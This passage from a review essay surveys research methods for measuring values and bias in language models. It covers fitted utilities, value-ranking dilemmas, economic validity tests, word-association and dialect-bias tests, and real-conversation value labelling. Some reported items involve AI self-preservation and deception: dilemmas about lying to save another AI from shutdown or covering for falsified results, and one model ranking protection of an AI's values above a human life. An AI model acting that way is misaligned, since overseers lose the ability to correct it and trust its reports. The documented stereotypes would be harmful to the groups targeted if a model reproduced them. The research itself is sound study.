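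The paper's best evidence that the utilities matter outside the A-or-B format comes from open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the ranking at least partly survives the change of format. These questions are still hypothetical, though, and the model doesn't have to give anything up to answer them.

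Khan and colleagues raised the main objection. They found that GPT-4o chose a neutral midpoint for every pair of countries when it was given that option, and concluded that the forced-choice format had created the national preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had expected something like this, writing that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly. They consider that denial misleading and treat the forced choices as informative.

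The researchers also describe answering "A" in both orders as a strategy for expressing indifference in a forced choice. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and this made the utilities fit better across many models. However, an ordinary bias towards A would produce the same pattern of answers, because a strong preference would override it and a weak one would not.

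If GPT-4o were indifferent between countries, its forced choices should have averaged out to a tie. Both teams found a hierarchy instead, so the model does lean towards some countries. Khan and colleagues' result shows that its answers don't express this lean when it can choose a neutral option. They averaged ratings and didn't estimate exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't show how GPT-4o would answer if it had to compare ten lives in one country with one in another and a neutral option was available.

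Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the outcomes models prefer work as goals. They had models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models compared the two pieces of work without seeing the outcomes named in the prompts.

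Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better work, since adding an appeal to try hard produced work that won 76.8% of the time against work from the same prompt without it. They also responded to some consequences, as work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against work with no cause attached.

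This is evidence against the idea that the fitted utilities are goals a model strives for, but weaker evidence against the idea that they would guide a choice between two actions. For example, a translator who would rather save cats than dogs may translate equally well for a cat charity and a dog charity, but still donate her own money to the cat charity.

### The same choices inside a writing task

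Models usually face such choices while doing another task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, therefore asked five models to make the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the results with those from asking the question alone. The models included Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers asked about every pair of 50 outcomes and allowed up to 768 tokens of reasoning before each answer.

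Rankings were broadly similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two contexts, where 1 means identical rankings. But the outcomes range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, so any sensible respondent would produce much of the same order. The finer order was less stable, and 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values or code above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for none of the regions in the Reddit post, the news article or the bare question.

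Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shifted by a factor of 2.47 at the median. They calculated each rate by dividing the utility of one outcome by that of another, with "no change" set to zero, so the rate becomes unstable when the second utility is close to zero. Mazeika and colleagues calculated their exchange rates between lives differently. To measure the shift, Trhlik and colleagues divided the largest of five rates by the smallest, which would exceed 1 even if the contexts differed only by noise. The average shift between two contexts was smaller, about 1.55.

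The researchers base their claim that context matters more than noise on a companion experiment, in which the models chose between countries on traits such as which has "better vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from this experiment whether the model's priorities changed or whether it was predicting what a Reddit user would write.

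### Sixteen values in 3,000 dilemmas

Utilities are assigned to outcomes, so a researcher still has to work out which values lie behind them. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks values directly, using a method called LitmusValues. It draws its 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity, from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models.

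The dilemmas began as 1,040 yes-or-no questions about risky behaviour by AI systems, such as whether a model would lie to save another AI from being shut down. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded each question into ten detailed situations, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of them. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has falsified test results for a medical treatment, but exposing the falsification would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also listed the values that support each of the two possible actions. Two people rated how well each value supported its action in 150 of the dilemmas, giving an average of 4.25 out of 5.

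The researchers counted each choice between two actions as a win for the values behind the chosen action over the values behind the other. They then calculated Elo ratings from these results, using the system that ranks chess players. A value gains points when it wins, and gains more when it beats a highly rated value. On the usual chess scale, a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%.

All the leading models tested ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. Care ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

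These ranks partly reflect how the dilemmas pair values with actions. Violating privacy is one of the seven risky behaviours the dilemmas cover, so privacy will often support the cautious action. A model that avoided anything risky would then choose the side supported by privacy, whether or not it valued privacy itself, and would choose against creativity wherever creativity supported the risky action. The human check confirmed that the values fit the actions, but not that the two sides of a dilemma were equally weighty.

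Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more, without describing a situation. They compared the models' stated rankings with those revealed by their choices in the dilemmas. The rank correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in the dilemmas.

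The researchers prefer the revealed rankings, partly because these were more consistent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude's revealed rankings scored 0.762 across five kinds of setting, such as healthcare and education, and its stated rankings scored 0.550 across five wordings of the question. GPT-4o's scores were closer, at 0.692 and 0.629. The revealed and stated scores aren't directly comparable, because changing the setting is a different test from changing the wording. A cautious model would also be consistent across settings if caution always supported the same values.

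### Letting the model answer "it depends"

The low correlations could come from the question format rather than from models failing to act on what they say. Both rankings came from forced choices, and "privacy or truthfulness?" is hard to answer without knowing the case. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 24 models and allowed two further answers, "equal preference" and "depends".

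Neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of the stated comparisons, depending on the model. Their effect on the correlation varied with where the researchers allowed them.

| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In the stated comparisons only | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
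| In the stated comparisons and the dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

A plausible explanation for the rise in the second row is that allowing neutral answers removes the choices a model makes only because it has to, and leaves the comparisons on which it has a definite view. If so, the apparent gap between Llama 3.1 405B's stated views and its behavior came largely from how the researchers asked for those views.

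The fall in the third row is harder to interpret because Mahajan and colleagues dropped every neutral answer before ranking the values. They wanted a complete order from 1 to 16, and neutral answers create ties. They excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model that was neutral in 98% of the dilemmas would have only 60 decisive choices for ranking 16 values. One would expect a correlation near zero from so little data, so it doesn't show that the model's choices contradict its stated values.

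Dropping neutral answers can also change which value comes first. In this invented example, each value takes part in 30 comparisons.

| Value | Wins | Losses | Neutral | Score with neutral answers dropped | Score with neutral answers as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 2 | 0 | 28 | 100% | 53% |
| Care | 15 | 5 | 10 | 75% | 67% |

If the researcher drops the neutral answers, honesty ranks first, based on two choices. If she counts each neutral answer as half a win, care ranks first. The second method suits "equal preference", which is a tie. It suits "depends" less well, because a model that chooses honesty in court and care at a deathbed has a preference in each case. No single ranking of the two values would be right for that model, and it would be more useful to report which circumstances change its choice. Mahajan and colleagues recommend that future studies model neutral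 answers instead of discarding them.

They also tried to close the gap by putting a model's own stated ranking into its system prompt before the dilemmas. This improved the correlation slightly for a few small models but worsened it for many others, including all the Claude models.

### Tests borrowed from economics

To estimate what clean rivers are worth to people, economists have long asked them to vote on a hypothetical tax. There is no market price to check the answers against, so economists test whether the answers respond to the things that ought to matter. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applied these tests to six language models.

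The researchers used a published survey about water quality in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for a cleaner-water policy that would charge it a fixed tax every year for five years. The researchers varied the tax from $20 to $3,000, the household's income, the size of the improvement and the area it covered, and drew ten votes for each combination.

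Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round draws, for a household with an income of $75,000. That included every vote on the $3,000 tax, which would cost the household $15,000 over the five years. When asked in an earlier round for the highest tax a household should accept, the model gave median answers of $575 to $1,650, depending on the policy, even though that household had a higher income of $100,000. GPT-4o mini showed the same conflict, with median answers of $400 to $1,200 but votes for the $3,000 tax 87% of the time.

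Haiku's votes were perfectly consistent from draw to draw, but they didn't respond to the price, so they fail as a measure of value. The economists' other tests check for the same kind of response.

| What changes | What should happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tax rises | Fewer yes votes | Clear fall for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra; none for Haiku 4.5 and little for GPT-4o mini |
| The policy delivers everything a smaller one does, and more | Worth at least as much | One violation, small enough to be noise |
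| The improvement is far from the household's home | Worth less | Held in all 33 comparisons |
| The area grows to include more than the local rivers | Worth at least as much | Sonnet 5 and Terra passed; Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight |
| The household is richer | Willing to pay more | Never fell in 69 comparisons |

The tests of size, distance and area are *scope tests*, and failing one is hard to excuse as a matter of taste. For example, Sonnet 4.5's votes implied that, for a household with an income of $35,000, an improvement to the local rivers was worth $1,620 a year, but the same improvement across the whole region, including those rivers, was worth $919.

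The two newest models passed every test of this kind, but their answers may still be wrong. For a household with an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's votes implied values about four times as high as those of people in the original survey, and Terra's implied values about six times as high. The models' values also rose one to about two times as fast as income, whereas economists usually find that people's values rise much more slowly. Some of the tests were easy to pass because no tax was above $3,000, and many of the models' values for rich households were higher than that.

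Alexander and Kling always listed "No" before "Yes" and haven't yet tested the reverse order. Haiku's votes could have stayed the same because it tended to choose the second option or agree to proposals. If so, the votes are an artefact, but the open answers aren't necessarily right either. They became 2.8 times as high when the researchers let Haiku reason before naming a figure.

Researchers could apply the same tests to the exchange rates between lives. Before estimating how many Americans GPT-4o would trade for one Japanese person, they could check how reliably it chooses to save 100 Americans over 50. If that preference is weak, the exchange rate mostly measures how little the number of people affects the model's choices.

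### Separating preferences from mistakes

Thurstone's formula treats every departure from a model's usual preference as random, but some departures are systematic. Suppose a model shares a fishery with another player and takes a large catch every year until the fish run out. It may value only its own income, or it may value conserving the fish but plan only one year ahead. In the second case, a researcher who assumes that the model plans perfectly will wrongly conclude that it values only income.

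Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate both what a language model values and how it falls short of pursuing those values. They give the language model one of 24 profiles describing what it should care about, then fit a model of the player to its moves in three games about shared resources. One part of the fitted model describes what the player values: its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The other part describes its shortcomings in pursuing those values. The player may discount the future, look only one step ahead on some turns, repeat its last move, or act at random.

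The language models also took 15 standard tests from behavioural economics that measure the same preferences one at a time. Preferences estimated from these tests didn't consistently predict how the models played the games, but a description fitted to one game helped predict play in the others. This suggests that the games measure something the isolated choices miss. However, the fitted description includes habits as well as preferences, and a model that tends to repeat its last move would be partly predictable in all three games whatever it valued.

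## Indirect tests of attitudes

A forced choice between lives in two countries makes it obvious what the researcher wants to know, and a model trained to avoid prejudice may give an unprejudiced answer for that reason. In an indirect test, the researcher sets a task without asking for an opinion, such as sorting words or judging a stranger from a tweet, and looks for associations that the model wouldn't state if asked. Most of these tests concern attitudes to groups of people.

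*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why researchers want indirect tests. GPT-4 showed almost no prejudice on ordinary tests. When a question invited it to blame someone from a particular group without enough evidence, it answered 98% of the time that there wasn't enough information. But on indirect tests, it reproduced many stereotypes.

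### From reaction times to word vectors

Psychologists have the same problem with people, and their best-known solution is the Implicit Association Test, introduced in 1998. A participant sorts words by pressing one of two keys. In the first round, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects share the other with unpleasant words. In the second, the pairing is reversed. If she sorts faster in the first round, the test counts this as an association between flowers and pleasant words.

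Psychologists still disagree about what the reaction times measure. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe two views. The traditional view is that the test detects attitudes people are unwilling or unable to express. The other is that it reflects associations people pick up from things that often appear together around them, whether or not they endorse those associations.

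In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues adapted the test to word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program computes from the company a word keeps in a large body of text, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. Take two sets of target words, X (programmer, engineer) and Y (nurse, librarian), and two sets of attribute words, A (he, man) and B (she, woman). For each target word w,

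s(w) = average cosine between w and the words in A − average cosine between w and the words in B,

and the effect size is

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the target words.

Suppose s is 0.10 for programmer, 0.06 for engineer, −0.08 for nurse and −0.04 for librarian. The first two average 0.08 and the last two average −0.06, a difference of 0.14. The standard deviation of all four is 0.084, so d is about 1.7. Halving every s would leave d unchanged, so tiny but consistent differences in similarity can produce a large effect size.

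Caliskan and colleagues found many of the same associations that appear in the human test. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) also found, with different word lists, that European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were. People's writing contains both opinions they hold openly and associations they haven't noticed, and *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the score mixes the two.

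### Sorting words between two names

Companies rarely release the vectors inside their assistants, so Bai and colleagues put the test into a prompt. They gave the model a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and told it to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. With equal numbers of family and work words,

bias = share of family words given to Julia + share of work words given to Ben − 1.

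A score of 1 means a perfectly stereotypical sorting, 0 means no overall pattern, and −1 means the reverse of the stereotype. If Julia gets three of seven family words and Ben gets six of seven work words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. (The paper gives this example, but the formula it prints divides by the number of words each name received, which would make the score 0.35.)

In spring 2024 the researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and four models based on Llama on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed a bias on 19 of them, and the larger models generally showed more bias. In one example, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" to five of seven sciences, which gives a bias score of 0.43.

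In the most extreme example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". This is less convincing evidence of racial bias than it looks, because the prompt didn't mention people, and English uses "black" and "dark" negatively in phrases unrelated to race, such as "black mood" and "dark days". The bias was smaller when the researchers used African and European names instead.

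Bai and colleagues then designed decision tasks to match the associations. In one, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. It also tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the white candidate for an executive's. The models refused to make about 20% of these decisions, but they never refused to sort words.

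To find out whether the associations predict the decisions, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in one prompt. When the association score was one point higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the model would discriminate about 73% of the time at a score of 1. But GPT-4 could see its own word pairings when it made the decisions, so it may have just stayed consistent with them. The researchers acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the association test, which limits what the decisions show about ordinary use.

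Apsel and Jones repeated the word-sorting test on newer models, with and without written reasoning before the answer. They ran the test 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes.

| Model | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

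The newer models still sort words by stereotype, although these averages cover only stereotypes that produced a consistent bias in the original study. The Claude comparison is the clearest evidence that reasoning matters, because it uses a single model with reasoning switched on and off. GPT-4.1 and o3 may differ in ways other than reasoning.

To test whether reasoning weakens all learned associations, Apsel and Jones ran a control with words that have no social meaning. "Cause" is neutral in itself but usually comes before something bad, as in "cause damage", while "restore" usually comes before something good. The models tended to pair words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning didn't reduce this tendency. So in Claude, at least, reasoning seems to weaken social stereotypes in particular, perhaps because post-training discourages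 them.

### The same message in two dialects

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested language models without mentioning any group. They adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They mainly used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", which is translated as "I am so happy when I wake up".

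The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. For an adjective x,

q(x) = average over all pairs of log [ P(x after the African American English text) / P(x after the standard text) ].

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after a tweet in African American English and 0.01 after its translation, the log ratio for that pair is log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average across pairs means the model associates the adjective more with African American English.

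They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most associated with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". When the prompt named Black people instead of quoting a tweet, the top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text indicated that a general bias against dialects or errors couldn't explain the results.

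Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' hidden stereotypes are more negative than any recorded experimentally in people. The comparison is uneven because the human studies, which began in 1933, asked people openly to describe African Americans. People might have been harsher if they had judged the same pairs of tweets as the models instead. The score is also relative, so "lazy" can top the list because its probability rises the most, even if the model still gives "kind" a much higher probability.

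The models' decisions about speakers are more worrying. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English. In an imaginary trial where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the time when it was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures combine tweets that were translations of each other with tweets that were not, so some of the difference may come from the tweets' topics, though the researchers report similar results for both kinds of text.

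Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been trained on human feedback. They scored the favourability of the models' adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt named Black people, the score rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. For the dialect texts, it barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Post-training had apparently changed how the model answered questions about race but not how it responded to dialect.

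These models are now outdated, and the closest repetition only partly updates the evidence. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, laziness and politeness. They rated the tweets in African American English more negatively, and the gap grew when they rated both versions side by side.

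The gap also tended to grow when the prompt named the dialect, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found that models became more positive when the prompt named the group. These results may not conflict, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race and showed no tweet, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and showed one. Kondapally and colleagues also asked for ratings of the tweet's content rather than of its writer. A model that calls a tweet with dropped letters less "articulate" may be judging the text by the rules of formal writing. That is unfair to speakers of the dialect, but it is weaker evidence of contempt for them.

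The method depends on good translations. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends it to Nigerian varieties of English and to decisions about housing, but a language model generated the Nigerian versions. Although two native speakers checked them, they still reflect the model's representation of Nigerian English.

### What "implicit" means here

In psychology, an implicit attitude is one that arises automatically, before a person has had time to reflect. The human test tries to detect such attitudes by measuring response speed. The word-sorting prompt doesn't measure speed, so it's unclear why its results should count as implicit. Bai and colleagues also seem to have reconsidered the term. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), called the measure "LLM Implicit Bias",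 while the published version calls it the "LLM Word Association Test".

In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the word-sorting task to people. They wanted to know how strongly people and models associate Straattaal with migrants. Straattaal ("street language") is a way of speaking Dutch that developed among young people in cities. It borrows words, such as "doekoe" (money), from languages including Sranan, which is spoken in Suriname.

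They first gave 83 Dutch speakers the reaction-time test. Participants responded much faster when Straattaal words shared a key with names such as Mohamed and Samira than with names such as Thomas and Laura. The average score was 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2. Seven models then did the word-sorting task with 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents.

| Model | Average bias (−1 to 1) |
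|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 |

Another 40 people did the word-sorting task four times each. Their average was 0.84, and in 100 of the 160 completed lists they assigned every Straattaal word to the migrant name and every standard word to the other name. Oldenhof and colleagues think these participants noticed the two kinds of words and sorted them deliberately. They conclude that in people the task mainly measures explicit attitudes indirectly, and doesn't capture automatic ones.

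This is persuasive, although the design made deliberate sorting more likely than necessary. Each person saw the same 12 words four times, and two of the four versions named the categories. The models' answers varied more from word to word, so the models may not have been following a single rule as the people apparently did. But the task can't show that the models' associations are automatic, since people who sort deliberately also get high scores.

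Oldenhof and colleagues also asked people and models directly how far they associated Straattaal with migrants. People's answers were weakly related to their reaction-time scores (a correlation of 0.19), while models' answers were more closely related to their word-sorting scores (0.58). The researchers suggest that, in a model, direct questions and the word-sorting task draw on the same learned associations. The comparison is loose, because one correlation is across people and the other is across seven models playing different roles, but it does not support the idea that models have a separate, hidden set of attitudes.

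The association may not reflect hostility. People who speak Straattaal made it about as strongly as people who don't, with reaction-time scores of 0.84 and 0.97. Straattaal emerged among migrants and their children, so a model that assigns "doekoe" to Mohamed may only be reflecting the word's origin. The sorting task doesn't measure whether the model judges people who use the word more negatively.

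### How probable a model finds a party's words

Another indirect method doesn't ask the model to do anything. The researcher feeds it a text that already exists and calculates how probable the model finds it. This suits base models, which usually can't answer surveys but assign a probability to every next token. Researchers can therefore compare a model before and after post-training on exactly the same texts. (Token likelihood as a way of reading survey answers uses the same probabilities, but only for the answer options.)

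Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, applied this to party programmes and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. They tested five base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and the post-trained version of each. One of their measures is perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. For example, a model that gave every token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Models split text into tokens differently, so the paper also uses −log₂ P(text) divided by the number of characters in the text.

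They used this second measure to rank five party families in each of ten languages, giving 4 points to the family whose programmes were easiest for the model to predict and 0 to the hardest. If a model treated the families alike, each should average 2. Social democratic parties averaged between 3.0 and 3.3, depending on the model, and nationalist and radical right parties between 0.4 and 0.8. Post-training made little difference to these scores or to the results for the European Parliament.

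This may not reflect a political leaning that the models acquired before post-training, because a text can be probable for many reasons unrelated to agreement. A model trained on a thousand articles condemning a slogan will predict the slogan easily. Large parties that have often governed probably take up more of the training data than small ones do, and a party that relies on stock phrases will be more predictable than one with an unusual style. The speeches themselves may also have been in the training data, as Lerner and Yvon acknowledge.

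Each token is easier to predict when more text comes before it, so a party with longer texts gets an advantage. To reduce this advantage, they sampled the programmes and national debates so that each party's texts had a similar spread of lengths. They don't describe doing this for the European Parliament.

Some of the results don't fit a political explanation. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, text from the European Parliament's socialists had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 17.8 for the centre-right and 17.9 for the Eurosceptic group that included the UK Independence Party. The liberals and the greens were well above all three, at 20.6 and 21.0. Lerner and Yvon report that in Portugal, the radical left Bloco de Esquerda and the far right Chega were the hardest to predict in both kinds of text. But in their figures for parliamentary debates, Chega was about level with the conservative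 CDS and the green party Livre, and all three were harder to predict than Bloco.

The stability of these scores under post-training is also less surprising than it sounds. Post-training changes what an assistant says when a user asks about immigration, but there is little reason to expect it to change how well the model predicts a transcript of someone else's speech. An assistant's stances could therefore change substantially without changing these scores.

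The measure is still useful for predicting translation quality. Across the eight groupings in the European Parliament, the models produced worse translations of speeches that were harder for them to predict. The correlation between perplexity and a standard automatic measure of translation quality ranged from −0.64 to −0.95 across models. Some politicians therefore get worse translations than others, whatever the cause. To isolate an attitude, a researcher would need pairs of texts that differ in political position but match in style and familiarity, much as Hofmann and colleagues matched their tweets.

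### What a gap between open and indirect answers means

A model that denies a stereotype but sorts words according to it could have a hidden attitude, which is the most obvious explanation, but it could also have just learned the stereotype or be doing its best with a strange task. A model told to write "Julia" or "Ben" after "wedding" has only the stereotype to base its choice on, and it can't answer "neither". The people in the Straattaal study received the same instructions and responded in much the same way.

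Asking a model about its answers doesn't establish whether they reflect an attitude or only the instructions. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word pairings when a follow-up question prompted it to reconsider, as one would expect if it had only been following instructions. But when Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its answers for bias, it mostly failed to find any. The drop in Claude's scores with reasoning is also ambiguous, since a model could use the reasoning to suppress a real attitude or to notice that the task encourages stereotyped answers.

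Knowing a stereotype is not a fault in itself. Bai and colleagues point out that a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype. The association would be an attitude, in the functional sense, if the model tended to treat people differently because of it. The linked decisions are therefore better evidence than the word pairings. The decisions in Hofmann and colleagues' study are the best evidence of this kind, because the models responded to dialect without any instruction to compare groups.

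Even these decisions came from cases with no real evidence, which Hofmann and colleagues left out to isolate the effect of dialect. A judge who had to decide a case from a single tweet would also have to rely on irrelevant clues. A witness or a fingerprint might outweigh the dialect completely, so the 6.6-point difference in convictions shows that dialect can influence the models' verdicts, but not how much it would in a realistic case.

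The size of the bias also depends on whether the model has to compare people. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one student at a time, it approved of women studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. When it had to assign one subject to a woman and the other to a man, it usually followed the stereotype. Like forced choices in general, comparison can turn a slight leaning into a consistent answer. The result is still relevant to uses that require comparison, such as ranking job applicants.

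## Values in free text and in real conversations

People usually ask a language model for help with things like a cover letter or a sister who has stopped speaking to them, and few give it a questionnaire. The model's values matter to them only if they affect its replies, which survey answers may predict poorly. GPT-3.5, for example, agreed with many Political Compass statements in the multiple-choice format but argued against them in free text. Some researchers therefore study free text, including what models write in real conversations.

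The drawback of free text is that a scorer has to interpret it. If a model advises a user to phone her sister, the scorer must decide whether the advice expresses forgiveness, family loyalty or just common sense. These studies involve thousands of replies, so the scorer is usually another language model, whose own tendencies can also affect the results.

### What Claude expresses in real conversations

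In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied 700,000 conversations that people had with the company's assistant, Claude, during one week in February 2025. About nine in ten of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to remove conversations that mainly called for facts, such as whether a line of code was valid, which left 308,210 (44%).

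Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each of these conversations and listed the values the assistant had shown, using labels of one to four words. No person read them, to protect users' privacy. The researchers counted any normative consideration that seemed to guide the reply as a value. This definition is much looser than one that requires a priority to hold across many situations, so "clarity" counts as a value alongside "child safety".

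The scorer produced 3,307 different labels and assigned about four per conversation. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). The researchers grouped the labels into five families. Practical values made up 31.4% of all mentions, and epistemic values, which concern knowledge and reasoning, made up 22.2%. The rest were social, protective and personal values.

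The commonest labels also varied least from task to task, while many rarer ones belonged to particular tasks. To find these, the researchers compared how often a value and a task occurred together with how often they would do so by chance. If O is the observed count, E is the count expected by chance, and p and q are the value's and the task's shares of all the labels,

r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q)).

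Suppose "historical accuracy" makes up 2% of 10,000 labels, and 5% of the labels come from conversations about controversial historical events. By chance, 10 labels would fall in both groups. If 40 do, r is 9.8, well above the 4.33 that the researchers required. The actual r for this pair was 24.55. "Healthy boundaries" was also disproportionately common in relationship advice, as was "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics.

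Huang and colleagues treat a higher r as a stronger association, but r also rises with the amount of data. Ten times as many conversations in the same proportions would raise the invented figure from 9.8 to 31. The results are therefore good evidence that the labels vary with the task, but r alone doesn't measure how much they vary.

### Whose values are they?

The scorer's instructions make it hard to separate Claude's values from the user's. The scorer had to look for places where the assistant "endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them", so an assistant that simply does what people ask will be scored as holding their values.

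In one of the paper's worked examples, from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, a user who sells artificial food wants shorter product titles. The assistant cuts a title beginning "Simulation Fruit Cream Pudding Cake Fake Mousse Cup Ornaments" to eight words. The scorer labeled the assistant's values as helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence, and the user's as clarity, conciseness and efficiency. Any assistant that did the job would have received much the same labels, whatever its priorities.

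The researchers recognise this difficulty. If Claude writes a prayer for someone, religious devotion guides the words, but it would be strange to conclude that Claude is devout. They reply that Claude's willingness to write the prayer implies some acceptance of it, since Claude refuses content it strongly disagrees with. That is fair, but Claude can accept a request without sharing the values behind it.

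Disagreements are better evidence of Claude's own values. In the 3% of conversations where Claude strongly resisted the user, its values matched the user's only 1.2% of the time, compared with 20.1% when it was supportive. When users wanted "rule-breaking" or "unrestricted expression", Claude responded with "ethical boundaries" and "harm prevention", which can't have come from them. But many of these users wanted content that Anthropic's usage policy forbids, so Claude's refusals might come from a narrow rule about such content rather than a general priority that would also shape its advice about a divorce.

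Differences in task also complicate comparisons between models. Huang and colleagues describe Claude 3 Opus as more "values-laden" than the Sonnet models because it more often supported users strongly and more often resisted them strongly. They say this tendency persists when the task is the same, but their figures only partly support that claim.

| Share of conversations | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
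|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support, all tasks | 27.8% | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Strong support, creative writing | 40.2% | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Strong support, software | 12.5% | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| Strong resistance, all tasks | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Strong resistance, creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Strong resistance, software | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

For single tasks, the Sonnet 3.5 column uses the mixed sample, 91% of which came from that model. Opus resisted users more often overall, but less often than either Sonnet model in both tasks the researchers compared. Its higher overall rate must come from other kinds of conversation, and people may have brought it more requests that any Claude model would resist.

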